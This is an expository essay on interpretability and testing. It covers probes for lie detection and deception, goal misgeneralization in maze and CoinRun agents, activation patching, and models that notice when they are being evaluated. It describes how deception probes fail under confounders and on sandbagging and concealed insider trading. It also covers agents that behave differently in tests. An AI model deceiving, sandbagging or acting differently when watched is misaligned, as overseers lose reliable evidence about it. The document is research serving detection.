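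Their experiment had two controls. To check for general damage, they removed the same number of random directions, which for part of speech reduced word-prediction accuracy only to 90%. To check whether the deletion had also removed other information, they gave the model the correct value of the property, retrained its final step, and tested whether its performance recovered.

The results depended on the conditions. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. Even under fixed conditions, unchanged performance does not prove that a model ignores a property. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same answer in another way.

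A fall in performance can also mislead, because any error in the probe carries over to the deletion. Suppose the investigator's probe gives equal weight to the two positions stored by the docking agent that steers by brightness, as above. In an ordinary scene, where both readings are +1, the formula deletes both. The agent loses its way, and the investigator wrongly concludes that it was steering by the flicker. Neither control would catch the mistake. Deleting a random direction would do little harm in a network with hundreds of activations, and giving the agent the beacon's position would restore its performance, because in ordinary scenes the beacon is also the brightest light. Kumar and colleagues make this criticism of amnesic probing in general, and show that the deletion can turn a classifier that ignored a property into one that depends on it.

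### A stress test for lie detectors

Researchers hope to use probes to detect when a language model is lying. The signal here is whether the model believes a statement is false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes by having models play characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*.

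Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, for a total of 8,916 responses. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered incorrectly. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an assistant with no incentive to lie.

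Most of the earlier probes seemed to work, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But in this test every true answer follows an instruction to be a helpful assistant and every false one follows an instruction to play a character, so a probe could separate them by detecting the instruction. A control for this, called *shared-persona prefill*, places both answers after the same instruction to play the character. With this control, a probe trained on statements that followed instructions to be honest or dishonest (below, the instruction probe) fell from 0.862 to 0.438, which is worse than guessing (0.5). Another, which reads the activations after the model has answered "Did you lie?", fell further, from 0.901 to 0.328.

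With both answers placed instead after the instruction to be a helpful assistant, the did-you-lie probe scored 0.991 and the instruction probe 0.819. The fall therefore does not seem to come merely from giving the model answers it did not write.

To find out what the probes were reading, von Klinski and colleagues made three sets of conflict cases, each of which sets truth against a suspected confounder:

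- **Likelihood.** A quiz awards points for wrong answers, and after many rounds the model becomes more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but is free to answer either way.
- **Compliance.** The instructions require an answer in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets and the incorrect one is in square brackets.

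The table shows AUROCs on Llama for four of the earlier probes and the researchers' new probe. The contradiction probe was trained on answers that repeat or contradict information in the model's instructions, and the fact probe on simple true and false statements.

| Probe | Separate instructions | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
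| Did-you-lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Contradiction | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Fact | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All four earlier probes did far worse than chance on compliance, generally rating a wrong answer in the right brackets as more truthful than a right answer in the wrong brackets. In most of their training data, the honest answers were presumably also the compliant ones.

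The new probe is almost the same as the fact probe, but its training data include questions where the instructions demand the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to always answer "No" and is asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" counts as honest, even though it disobeys the instruction and the model is very unlikely to say it. Adding these questions raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the shared-persona score from 0.885 to 0.976. This is good evidence that changing a probe's training data can sometimes repair a shortcut.

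The perfect scores on the three confounder tests are less impressive because the researchers designed the training data with those confounders in mind. The shared-persona result is more informative because the probe never trained on characters. It did worst on fictional characters, scoring 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books on Gemma 3. But it was the only probe whose average score across all characters was at least 0.900 on all three models, with or without the shared persona.

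The three confounders do not fully explain the failures. The contradiction probe did worst of the four on compliance, yet its performance barely dropped under the shared persona. On Gemma 4, the did-you-lie probe scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three confounder tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona, so something else must have caused that failure. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounders to identify. Their own probe could depend on one of them.

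Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a lie. A probe that tracks whether an answer is in character will classify the flat-earther's false answers as sincere, which is wrong under the researchers' definition but reasonable under others. The researchers chose their definition because a false answer can harm users whether or not the model is playing a role.

### Do probes transfer to new kinds of deception?

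Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that deception is too varied for a single probe to detect. They trained 2,000 probes of the instruction type, in which the model receives the same factual statements after an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of layer, facts and words to read accounted for less than 6% altogether.

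Natarajan and colleagues then tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses. A probe trained with the usual instructions, to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had AUROCs from 0.374 to 0.984, averaging 0.689. The best single replacement raised the average by only 0.032. The average rose by 0.108 when they chose a different probe for each dataset from a collection aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. This gain is an upper limit, because they picked each probe by its results on the test data. When they generated new test sets for 16 known kinds of deception, the probe designed for a given kind beat the usual one in 12 cases but ranked among the best three in only 8.

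The usual probe also wrongly flagged fiction as deceptive. It did the same with a truthful answer about faults in the 737 MAX, given by a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie, which resembles the compliance problem in the stress test. Some of the variety they attribute to deception may therefore come from confounders in the training instructions. The new probe in the stress test handled many characters without a separate version for each, but all of those characters simply made false statements, so its success does not show that one probe would also detect concealment or half-truths.

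The activations contained enough information to detect the deception. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. The difficulty is finding the right directions in the activations without examples of the deception one wants to catch.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) study this difficulty in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on other kinds of deception, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and a trader's reports that conceal insider trading. The probe scored 0.606 on sandbagging and 0.706 on the reports.

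They then broke the role-playing activations down into 100 principal components, the directions along which those activations vary most, and searched for a subset that would transfer. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved results on the new kind of deception, but still trained the probe's weights only on the role-playing data. The probe scored 0.929 on the reports with about 15 components and 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14. Both scores were close to those of probes trained directly on those datasets. The components that the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full set of activations, which suggests that the probe may have learned surface features of the role-playing scenarios.

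Selecting components this way requires labelled examples of the new deception, which a monitor may not have. Yoo and Skapars instead showed a language model the examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, and asked it to describe the contrast and judge how well that contrast would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on the reports, recovering 78% of the possible improvement without any examples of the new deception. The method helped least on sandbagging, the dataset least like the training data, where the probe scored 0.662 and recovered only 25%. Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the probed model uses the directions they selected.

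## How much can tests under changed conditions tell?

A tester who can stage a conflict case can find out which rule the agent follows in it without a probe. For example, the tester can moor a trawler with a floodlight near the dock and watch where the agent steers. The result is direct evidence about scenes of that kind. How far it extends to other scenes depends on how the tester chose this one and what else the tester has tried.

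### Designing a conflict test

The tester starts by listing the features that accompanied the signal in training. In the docking agent's training scenes, the beacon was the brightest light, and it may also have been the highest above the water and the only white one. The tester then builds scenes in which one of these features belongs to a different light and everything else stays the same (for a language model, the change might be as small as a reworded prompt). If a trawler's lamp is brighter, higher and whiter than the beacon, a boat that heads for it has failed, but the tester cannot tell which feature misled it.

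The tester should also move only the flicker to another lamp, so that the signal is on one lamp and all the listed proxies (brightness, height and colour) are still on the original. An agent that heads for whichever lamp has most of the four features would fail this test, although it would pass every test that moved only one proxy.

If the floodlight dazzles the camera and the boat goes in circles, its failure to reach the dock does not show that the agent follows brightness. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a failure of capability, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible, from *goal misgeneralization*, in which it competently pursues the wrong goal. To illustrate a capability failure, they changed the contrast of the picture that a game-playing agent received.

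They also propose telling the two apart by comparing how probable the agent's path would be if it were seeking some particular square of a grid with how probable it would be if a simple mechanism were reacting to whatever lay directly ahead. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, while a path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point had a probability of about 7%. Langosco and colleagues constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Most experimenters use rougher measures of competence. For example, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, counted the steps agents took to reach an object in a small maze. Trained agents took 4 on average and random ones took 96.

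An agent can also reach the right object by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an invisible object in the maze and found that an agent on its way to something else stepped on it about 20% of the time. They therefore counted a rate of 80% as a full preference for one object over another.

### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues ran this kind of test on CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels that varied in many ways but always had the coin at the right-hand end, so running to the end earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

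Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. Other tasks needed more variety. An agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

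Without a baseline, a score on conflict levels can be misread as partial success. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original experiment, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with random coin positions. A policy that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. With so many levels, the difference is too large to be chance, but it could easily come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Armstrong and colleagues also watched the agent jump against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

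A better baseline would have the trained agent's skills but no information about the coin. Langosco and colleagues approximated this by measuring how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. Even their agent trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin less often than in this baseline, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

The failure showed that the agent was not seeking the coin, but not what it was following instead. Each level ends at a tall wall on the right, so the agent might have been running to the wall or just running right. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and continued right. The agent's network also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and helps guide training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the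 wall, so someone using them to predict the agent's behaviour would have expected it to stop there.

### How rare can conflict cases be in training?

Friedl and colleagues proved their lemma about wrong goals for training that contains no conflict cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a few may not solve the problem. If 1% of training scenes are conflict cases, and training can stop at any agent within one percentage point of the best possible success rate, then training can stop at an agent that follows brightness. In a harbour where 90% of scenes are conflict cases, that agent will succeed only 10% of the time.

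Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small mazes with random walls, varying the share of conflict levels in training from none to all. The table's last column gives the share at which standard training began to produce agents that pursued the true goal.

| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Conflict levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
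| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the keys and chests environment, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a sensible way to open chests. Conflict levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent that has learned to value keys wastes time picking up keys it cannot use.

The researchers measured true and proxy return separately. Return is the total reward an agent collects, and is defined so that later rewards count slightly less. They scored each trained agent by the true goal on 256 conflict levels, and also scored its behaviour on such levels by the proxy goal, which they had never rewarded. They also measured its true return on ordinary levels. The agents had low true returns but high proxy returns on conflict levels, and they did well on ordinary levels, so they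 could still find their way around and were going to the wrong place. The low true returns alone would not have shown this, because the agents might just have been lost. If both returns had been low on conflict levels, the agents could have been either lost or following a third cue. The measurement was less clean in keys and chests, where the researchers could not define a neat proxy reward and instead counted how many keys the agent was carrying.

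They also needed a realistic maximum score. In the corner maze, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of the randomly generated conflict levels, so no agent could reach it every time. They used the score of agents trained only on conflict levels as that maximum.

The thresholds in the table depend on the training setup, so a developer can't assume that the 2% from CoinRun will be enough elsewhere. In the dish maze, the researchers deliberately made the proxy easy to learn by giving the agent six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, standard training was fairly robust even when conflict levels were very rare. Longer training also helped a little. With conflict levels at 0.1%, agents in the dish maze gradually stopped following the proxy when trained past the usual length.

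Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose making the training process search for conflict cases, so that nobody has to identify the proxy first. An adversary, a program that chooses the training levels, favours those on which the agent has the highest *regret*, meaning the best possible return minus the agent's own. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so the adversary shows it more levels with the cheese elsewhere. The goal of *minimax-regret* training is an agent with the smallest possible worst-case regret. The researchers prove that an agent within a small margin of this ideal is within the same margin of the best possible return on every mix of levels the adversary could have chosen.

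In the corner maze, every tested version of this method worked when 1% of training levels were conflict levels, while standard training failed. The strongest version worked in all three mazes even when only one training level in 100,000 was a conflict level. But it used exact regrets, which a program could calculate only because the mazes were small. When the same adversary had to estimate regret in keys and chests, the method did worse than standard training. The method also depends on correct rewards in conflict levels and on an adversary that can find or create such levels. When the training data had no conflict levels, it worked only if the adversary could edit ordinary levels into conflict levels.

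Even agents that did well on average could fail when the cheese was in certain places. The researchers made 122 versions of one maze from the corner environment, each with the cheese in a different place. Some agents reached it in most versions but not all. A tester who tried only a handful of positions could easily have missed these failures.

### What a clean record is worth

If the docking agent passes 300 conflict tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 1%, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. In general, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

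The calculation assumes independent trials. If the tester ran ten scenes in each of 30 harbours, and whether the agent fails depends only on the harbour, then the 300 scenes amount to 30 trials and the bound is about 9.5%. The bound also covers only the conditions the tester sampled. If 2% of real nights include a fishing boat with a flickering lamp, and no test includes one, the agent could fail on all of those nights and still pass every test.

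The bound also doesn't carry over to a retrained copy. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed. Exactly one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

Tests that change one cue at a time can also miss failures that depend on a combination of cues. Ten cues with two possible values each, such as a floodlight that is present or absent, give 1,024 combinations. A tester who starts from an ordinary scene and changes one cue at a time tries only 11 of them. Suppose the agent follows the flicker when it can see it, but heads for the brightest light when rain on the lens obscures the flicker. It docks with a floodlight alone, because it can still see the flicker, and with rain alone, because the beacon is the brightest light. It heads for the trawler only when both are present, so it passes every one-cue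 test.

Setting all ten cues at random in every scene is a better way to find such rules. Any particular combination of three values then appears in one scene in eight, so a set of 300 scenes will almost certainly include it. But if the agent fails only on one exact combination of all ten, there is about a 75% chance that none of the 300 scenes will contain it. Random combinations also make failures harder to explain, so it makes sense to use them to find a failure, then change one cue at a time to diagnose it.

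Testers can sometimes predict behaviour in untested combinations from behaviour in tested ones. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to seek objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. They then had each agent choose between the two objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 attempts per pair. Training had not determined how the agents should choose in most of these cases. Brown and Young could still summarise an agent's choices by giving each object a score, with the agent more likely to choose the object with the higher score. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the rest.

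This is encouraging for anyone who can test only a sample of cases, but about one pair in ten was still wrong, and the pairs differed only in colour and shape. The agents' choices also depended on their whole training history. Agents trained to seek one object and then another still tended to pursue features of the first, even when the second object did not share them. A tester's list of candidate cues should therefore include those from earlier stages of training.

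### Cues nobody listed and conditions nobody can stage

A conflict test can separate only the cues that the tester thought to vary. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, which suggests that it had learned the colour rather than the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and found that this was not quite right. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents preferred the line to the yellow gem, as if they had learned the shape after all. This seems to be because the agents receive images as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, while green is bright in the green grid but dark in the red one. An agent that had learned to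 find the yellow line in the green grid would therefore find a green line there too. Which grid an agent relied on varied with the random seed.

Neither "colour" nor "shape" described what most of these agents had learned, though a person would naturally consider those two options. The colour-channel explanation is also incomplete, because the strength of an agent's preference for a green line over a red one accounted for only 56% of the variation in its preference for the gem over the red line.

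The original test had another problem that was hard to spot in the full-size pictures. The game shrinks each picture before passing it to the agent, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that this erased line-shaped objects about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. The agent may sometimes have gone to the gem because it was the only object left in the picture. The agent still preferred the yellow gem to the red line after this was fixed, but a tester could not have known that in advance, so it is worth checking what the agent receives before drawing conclusions from its choice.

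Some conditions are too dangerous or expensive to create for a test, and others do not exist yet. A simulator helps only if its builders included the features that matter. Nobody can observe how an agent responds to real authority over a power grid without giving it that authority. Evidence about such cases has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from activations recorded under familiar conditions.

Tests also cannot reveal behaviour that occurs only outside tests. An agent can behave this way without intending to deceive. If every test of the docking agent uses a tank of still water, an agent that follows the flicker in still water and brightness in waves will pass them all. Still water is then a proxy for "this is a test". Language models can pick up much subtler signs, such as an implausible scenario or a task that looks designed for grading. More tests do not help if they all contain such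 signs.

Developers' recent reports suggest this is already a practical problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and lists the model's awareness of evaluations among the limits on its alignment results. The evaluator Apollo, quoted by the news site Transformer, concluded that because of this awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, the rate at which Claude Mythos Preview remarked on being tested in an automated audit was about 30% higher than an earlier model's. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more frequent and differently worded refusals.

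What a model writes about being tested is an imperfect measure of whether it is responding to signs of a test, since it could respond to them without mentioning them. Testers can remove the signs they know about, but they may not know which ones the model uses, as with any other proxy. Conflict cases make this harder because they are unusual by design, and a sharp disagreement between the signal and a proxy may itself be a sign of a test.

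## How would changing a suspected internal proxy answer the question?

An investigator who cannot moor a trawler near the dock, or who suspects that the agent will recognise a test, can instead change the numbers the agent computes from the scene. If the agent stores the position of the brightest light in its activations, the investigator can overwrite that position and watch whether the boat turns. A change in steering shows that the agent uses the edited part, at least in that scene. A successful probe cannot show this, because the agent may not use the information the probe detects.

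### Ablation, steering and patching

Suppose the docking agent has two internal variables, f for the direction of the flickering light and g for the direction of the brightest light. Both are in degrees, and positive numbers mean right. The flicker-follower steers by f, the brightness-follower by g, and the mixed agent by 0.7f + 0.3g. In an ordinary scene with the beacon 20 degrees to the right, f and g are both 20, and all three agents turn 20 degrees right.

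Ablation replaces a variable with a value that carries no information about the current scene. Zero ablation sets the variable to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many scenes. If lights appear equally often on both sides, the average of g is also zero. After either ablation of g, the brightness-follower goes straight, the mixed agent turns 14 degrees and the flicker-follower still turns 20. The result measures how much the steering depends on g being correct in the scenes tested.

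Zero means "dead ahead" here, so it is not a neutral value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because a zero activation has no special meaning in most networks. They also warn about backup components, which take over when an investigator disables the usual one. In one study they cite, backups restored about 70% of the lost contribution, so an ablation can make an important component look minor.

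In interpretability research, steering means adding a chosen vector v to the activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Adding 10 to g would turn the brightness-follower 10 degrees further right, the mixed agent 3 degrees and the flicker-follower not at all. Steering measures how the output responds to a change in the activations, which can be larger than any real scene would produce.

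Patching takes the replacement value from another run of the same network. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The investigator runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt for comparison. The investigator then repeats the Colosseum run, replacing one activation vector with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the saved vector was enough to carry over that difference between the two runs.

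Call the run that supplies the activations the source and the run that receives them the base. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give the formulas for two versions. Whole-state patching replaces the base activations h_b with the source activations h_s. Subspace patching replaces h_b with

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).

The columns of P are orthogonal unit vectors in activation space. Multiplying by PPᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions, so the rest of the base activation stays the same. With a single direction d, the formula becomes h_b + (d·(h_s − h_b))d.

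Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. The two tests can give different results. For example, if a component responds only when two earlier components are both active, restoring just one of them has no effect, but disabling either one stops the response.

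### Swapping the flicker and the brightness

The test uses two ordinary scenes. The beacon is 20 degrees to the left in the base scene and 20 degrees to the right in the source scene, and it is the brightest light in both. The investigator runs an agent on the base scene and patches in f, g or both from the source scene.

| Patched from the source | f | g | Flicker-follower | Brightness-follower | Mixed agent |
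|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −20 | −20 | 20° left | 20° left | 20° left |
| f only | 20 | −20 | 20° right | 20° left | 8° right |
| g only | −20 | 20 | 20° left | 20° right | 8° left |
| Both | 20 | 20 | 20° right | 20° right | 20° right |

The two middle rows distinguish all three agents, even though neither scene is a conflict case, because the patch creates the conflict inside the agent. Patching also measures how much the mixed agent relies on f and on g. Patching f moves its steering by 28 degrees out of a possible 40, or 70%, and patching g moves it by the other 12 degrees.

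Because these agents are so simple, the effects add up exactly. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that in general, the effect of patching the whole state equals the sum of the effects of patching its orthogonal parts only to a first approximation. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state if patching the rest pushes the output back.

The experiment also requires holding the other variable fixed. If the agent computed g partly from f, patching f would also change g, and the investigator would have to restore g's original value. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, call this clamping.

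### Cues that have never disagreed

The swap works only if the investigator knows which activations hold f and which hold g. The investigator can't learn this from ordinary scenes alone, because f equals g in all of them.

Suppose each agent has two activations, one holding f and the other g. The base activations are (−20, −20) and the source activations are (20, 20), so the difference, (40, 40), includes the changes in both flicker and brightness. Whole-state patching copies both changes, and all three agents turn right, as in the table's last row. This result is no better evidence that an agent follows flicker than that it follows brightness.

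Looking for a narrower direction in the same data does not help. The two activations are equal in every ordinary scene, so the direction that best fits the beacon's position is d = (1/√2, 1/√2). The formula for a single direction then gives (20, 20) again.

The investigator could instead patch the first activation alone, which gives (20, −20). If the boat turns, the agent steers by the first activation. But that activation has matched both the flicker and the brightness in every recording, so the investigator still does not know which of them it represents, or which it will track when a trawler arrives.

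Patching is therefore subject to the same confounding as the data. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a positive result identifies activations that process the difference between the two prompts. One advantage of patching over ablation is that the investigator can choose prompts that differ in only one respect, such as two landmarks in the same sentence. When a shortcut has never failed, the available scenes include no pair that separates it from the signal.

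Kadu and colleagues state that, in general, an experiment can distinguish two candidate mechanisms only if their predictions differ at some internal state the experiment reaches. In the earlier two-weight example, the two agents' results differ by 0.8(s − p), which is zero whenever s equals p. Whole-state patches between ordinary scenes reach only states where s equals p, so running more of them cannot distinguish the agents.

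In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about language. They argue that testing whether a model's representation of sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases where one changes and the other does not.

Partial confounding can also mislead. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures that never contained a certain artificial microscope mark, so it could not have learned to rely on the mark. They then examined the classifier using pictures in which the mark was correlated with melanoma. As the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the mark's importance according to a linear probe also rose, reaching 12% of the total across all the concepts they tested. Patching along that probe's direction might well have changed the diagnosis, because the direction would partly have encoded melanoma.

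Rane and colleagues' own method considers all the concepts together and assigns shared variation to whichever concept contributes most. It assigned less than 1% to the mark in the last two layers. But even at a correlation of 0.94, some pictures have only the mark or only melanoma. If the two always occurred together, the data would give no basis for dividing the shared variation between them.

According to Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, a few exceptions to a correlation can be enough in principle to separate two concepts, but methods differ in practice. They generated sentences in which positive sentiment and scientific subject matter were correlated to varying degrees, then tried to recover each concept from the activations of two language models. Probes did equally well at correlations up to 0.5 and worse above that. A method trained on the differences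 between pairs of sentences performed consistently even at complete correlation, though probes did better up to about 0.9. Joshi and colleagues explain that this method cannot recover sentiment and topic separately if they change together in every pair.

For the docking agent, one recording with the flicker on the right and the brightest light on the left would show which activation is which. A scene with no beacon might also show this, if the investigator moves the brightest light and records what changes. But an investigator who can show the agent a conflict scene can simply watch where it steers. The patch becomes useful when the conflict scene is artificial, such as two lamps in a laboratory. If the labels learned from the lamps still hold in real harbours, the investigator can use them to swap activations in recordings from thousands of harbours where nobody could moor a trawler to create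 the same conflict.

Without a scene in which the cues conflict, the only way to separate them is to construct a state such as (20, −20) by hand. The agent's later layers have never received such a state, so an odd response might reveal little about what the boat would do on a real night.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

So far the hypothesis has been that a variable matters. A stronger hypothesis is that the network carries out a particular algorithm, with each step in a particular place. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides a theory for testing such hypotheses. The investigator writes down the algorithm, matches each of its variables to a set of activations, and performs the same swap in the algorithm and the network. Geiger and colleagues call the swap an *interchange intervention* and recommend treating the term as a synonym for activation patching. If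 the network's output always matches the algorithm's, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of the swaps.

Their worked example is a network that receives two pairs of shapes. It should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. The proposed algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and then compares the two results. Consider these inputs:

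- Base: triangle and triangle, then triangle and square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "false".
- Source: square and triangle, then triangle and triangle. The first pair does not match and the second does, so the answer is again "false".

If the result for the first pair is copied from the source into the base, neither pair counts as matching any more, so the algorithm predicts "true". A network that carries out the algorithm will also switch to "true" when the investigator copies the corresponding activations, even though it answered "false" in both original runs. This prediction is demanding because copying the source's answer would not produce "true".

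*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It can be low even when ordinary accuracy is perfect. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that gets every input right but gives different outputs from a proposed algorithm on some swaps. That match between algorithm and network must therefore be wrong, although another might be right.

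However, a perfect score does not show which signal the agent tracks. Suppose the investigator tests two algorithms for the docking agent, "find the flickering light and steer to it" and "find the brightest light and steer to it", and matches the stored position in each to the same activation. When the investigator swaps that activation between ordinary scenes, both algorithms predict that the boat will turn to where the beacon was in the source scene. If the agent steers by that activation, both score 100%.

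Swapping variables one at a time can also miss combinations, just as changing one cue at a time can. Suppose the agent that follows brightness only when rain obscures the flicker has a rain variable in addition to f and g. In a dry, ordinary scene, patching either g or the rain variable alone changes nothing, and only patching both exposes the shortcut.

Kadu and colleagues calculate how much patching one variable at a time can miss. In the simplest case they analyse, each variable affects the later ones linearly, and the output is a cubic polynomial in the variables. With two variables, the polynomial has 10 coefficients, but patching them one at a time provides only 7 independent constraints on those coefficients. With five variables, this kind of patching provides 16 constraints on 56 coefficients.

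Real networks may stay close to simple addition. Kadu and colleagues tested a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that identifies which of two people in a sentence should receive something. One component copies a name to the output, and earlier components direct it away from the wrong name. The researchers fixed what the copying component produced, changed an earlier component, and measured whether the copying component's effect on the answer stayed the same. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size, but the largest change in a typical run was 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. The result covers one well-studied circuit, so it doesn't show that an agent with a hidden shortcut would behave as simply.

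### Redirecting a mouse in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines in detail the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking maze agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese had always been somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares.

They looked at a layer about halfway through the network. Its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that works like a coarse map of the maze. By moving the cheese and inspecting the grids, they found 11 channels with high values at the cheese's position.

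They then patched those 11 channels from one maze into another and looked at the *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the network's most likely move there changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, and in 11% of cases when it was in the same place in both mazes. The difference shows that the network uses the cheese's position as recorded in these channels. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something else that affects the route.

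The effect was weaker when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Patching from a randomly chosen maze changed the action probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% when the cheese's position matched. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this difference was smaller than they would expect if the channels recorded only the cheese's position. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%.

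They could also redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in one channel to 5.5, which often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze. They scored each edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gave to the moves along the shortest path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese they had not found.

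In their steering experiments, they subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the result the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it unexpectedly made no difference. An investigator who had only added the vector might have concluded that the network did not use the information in it.

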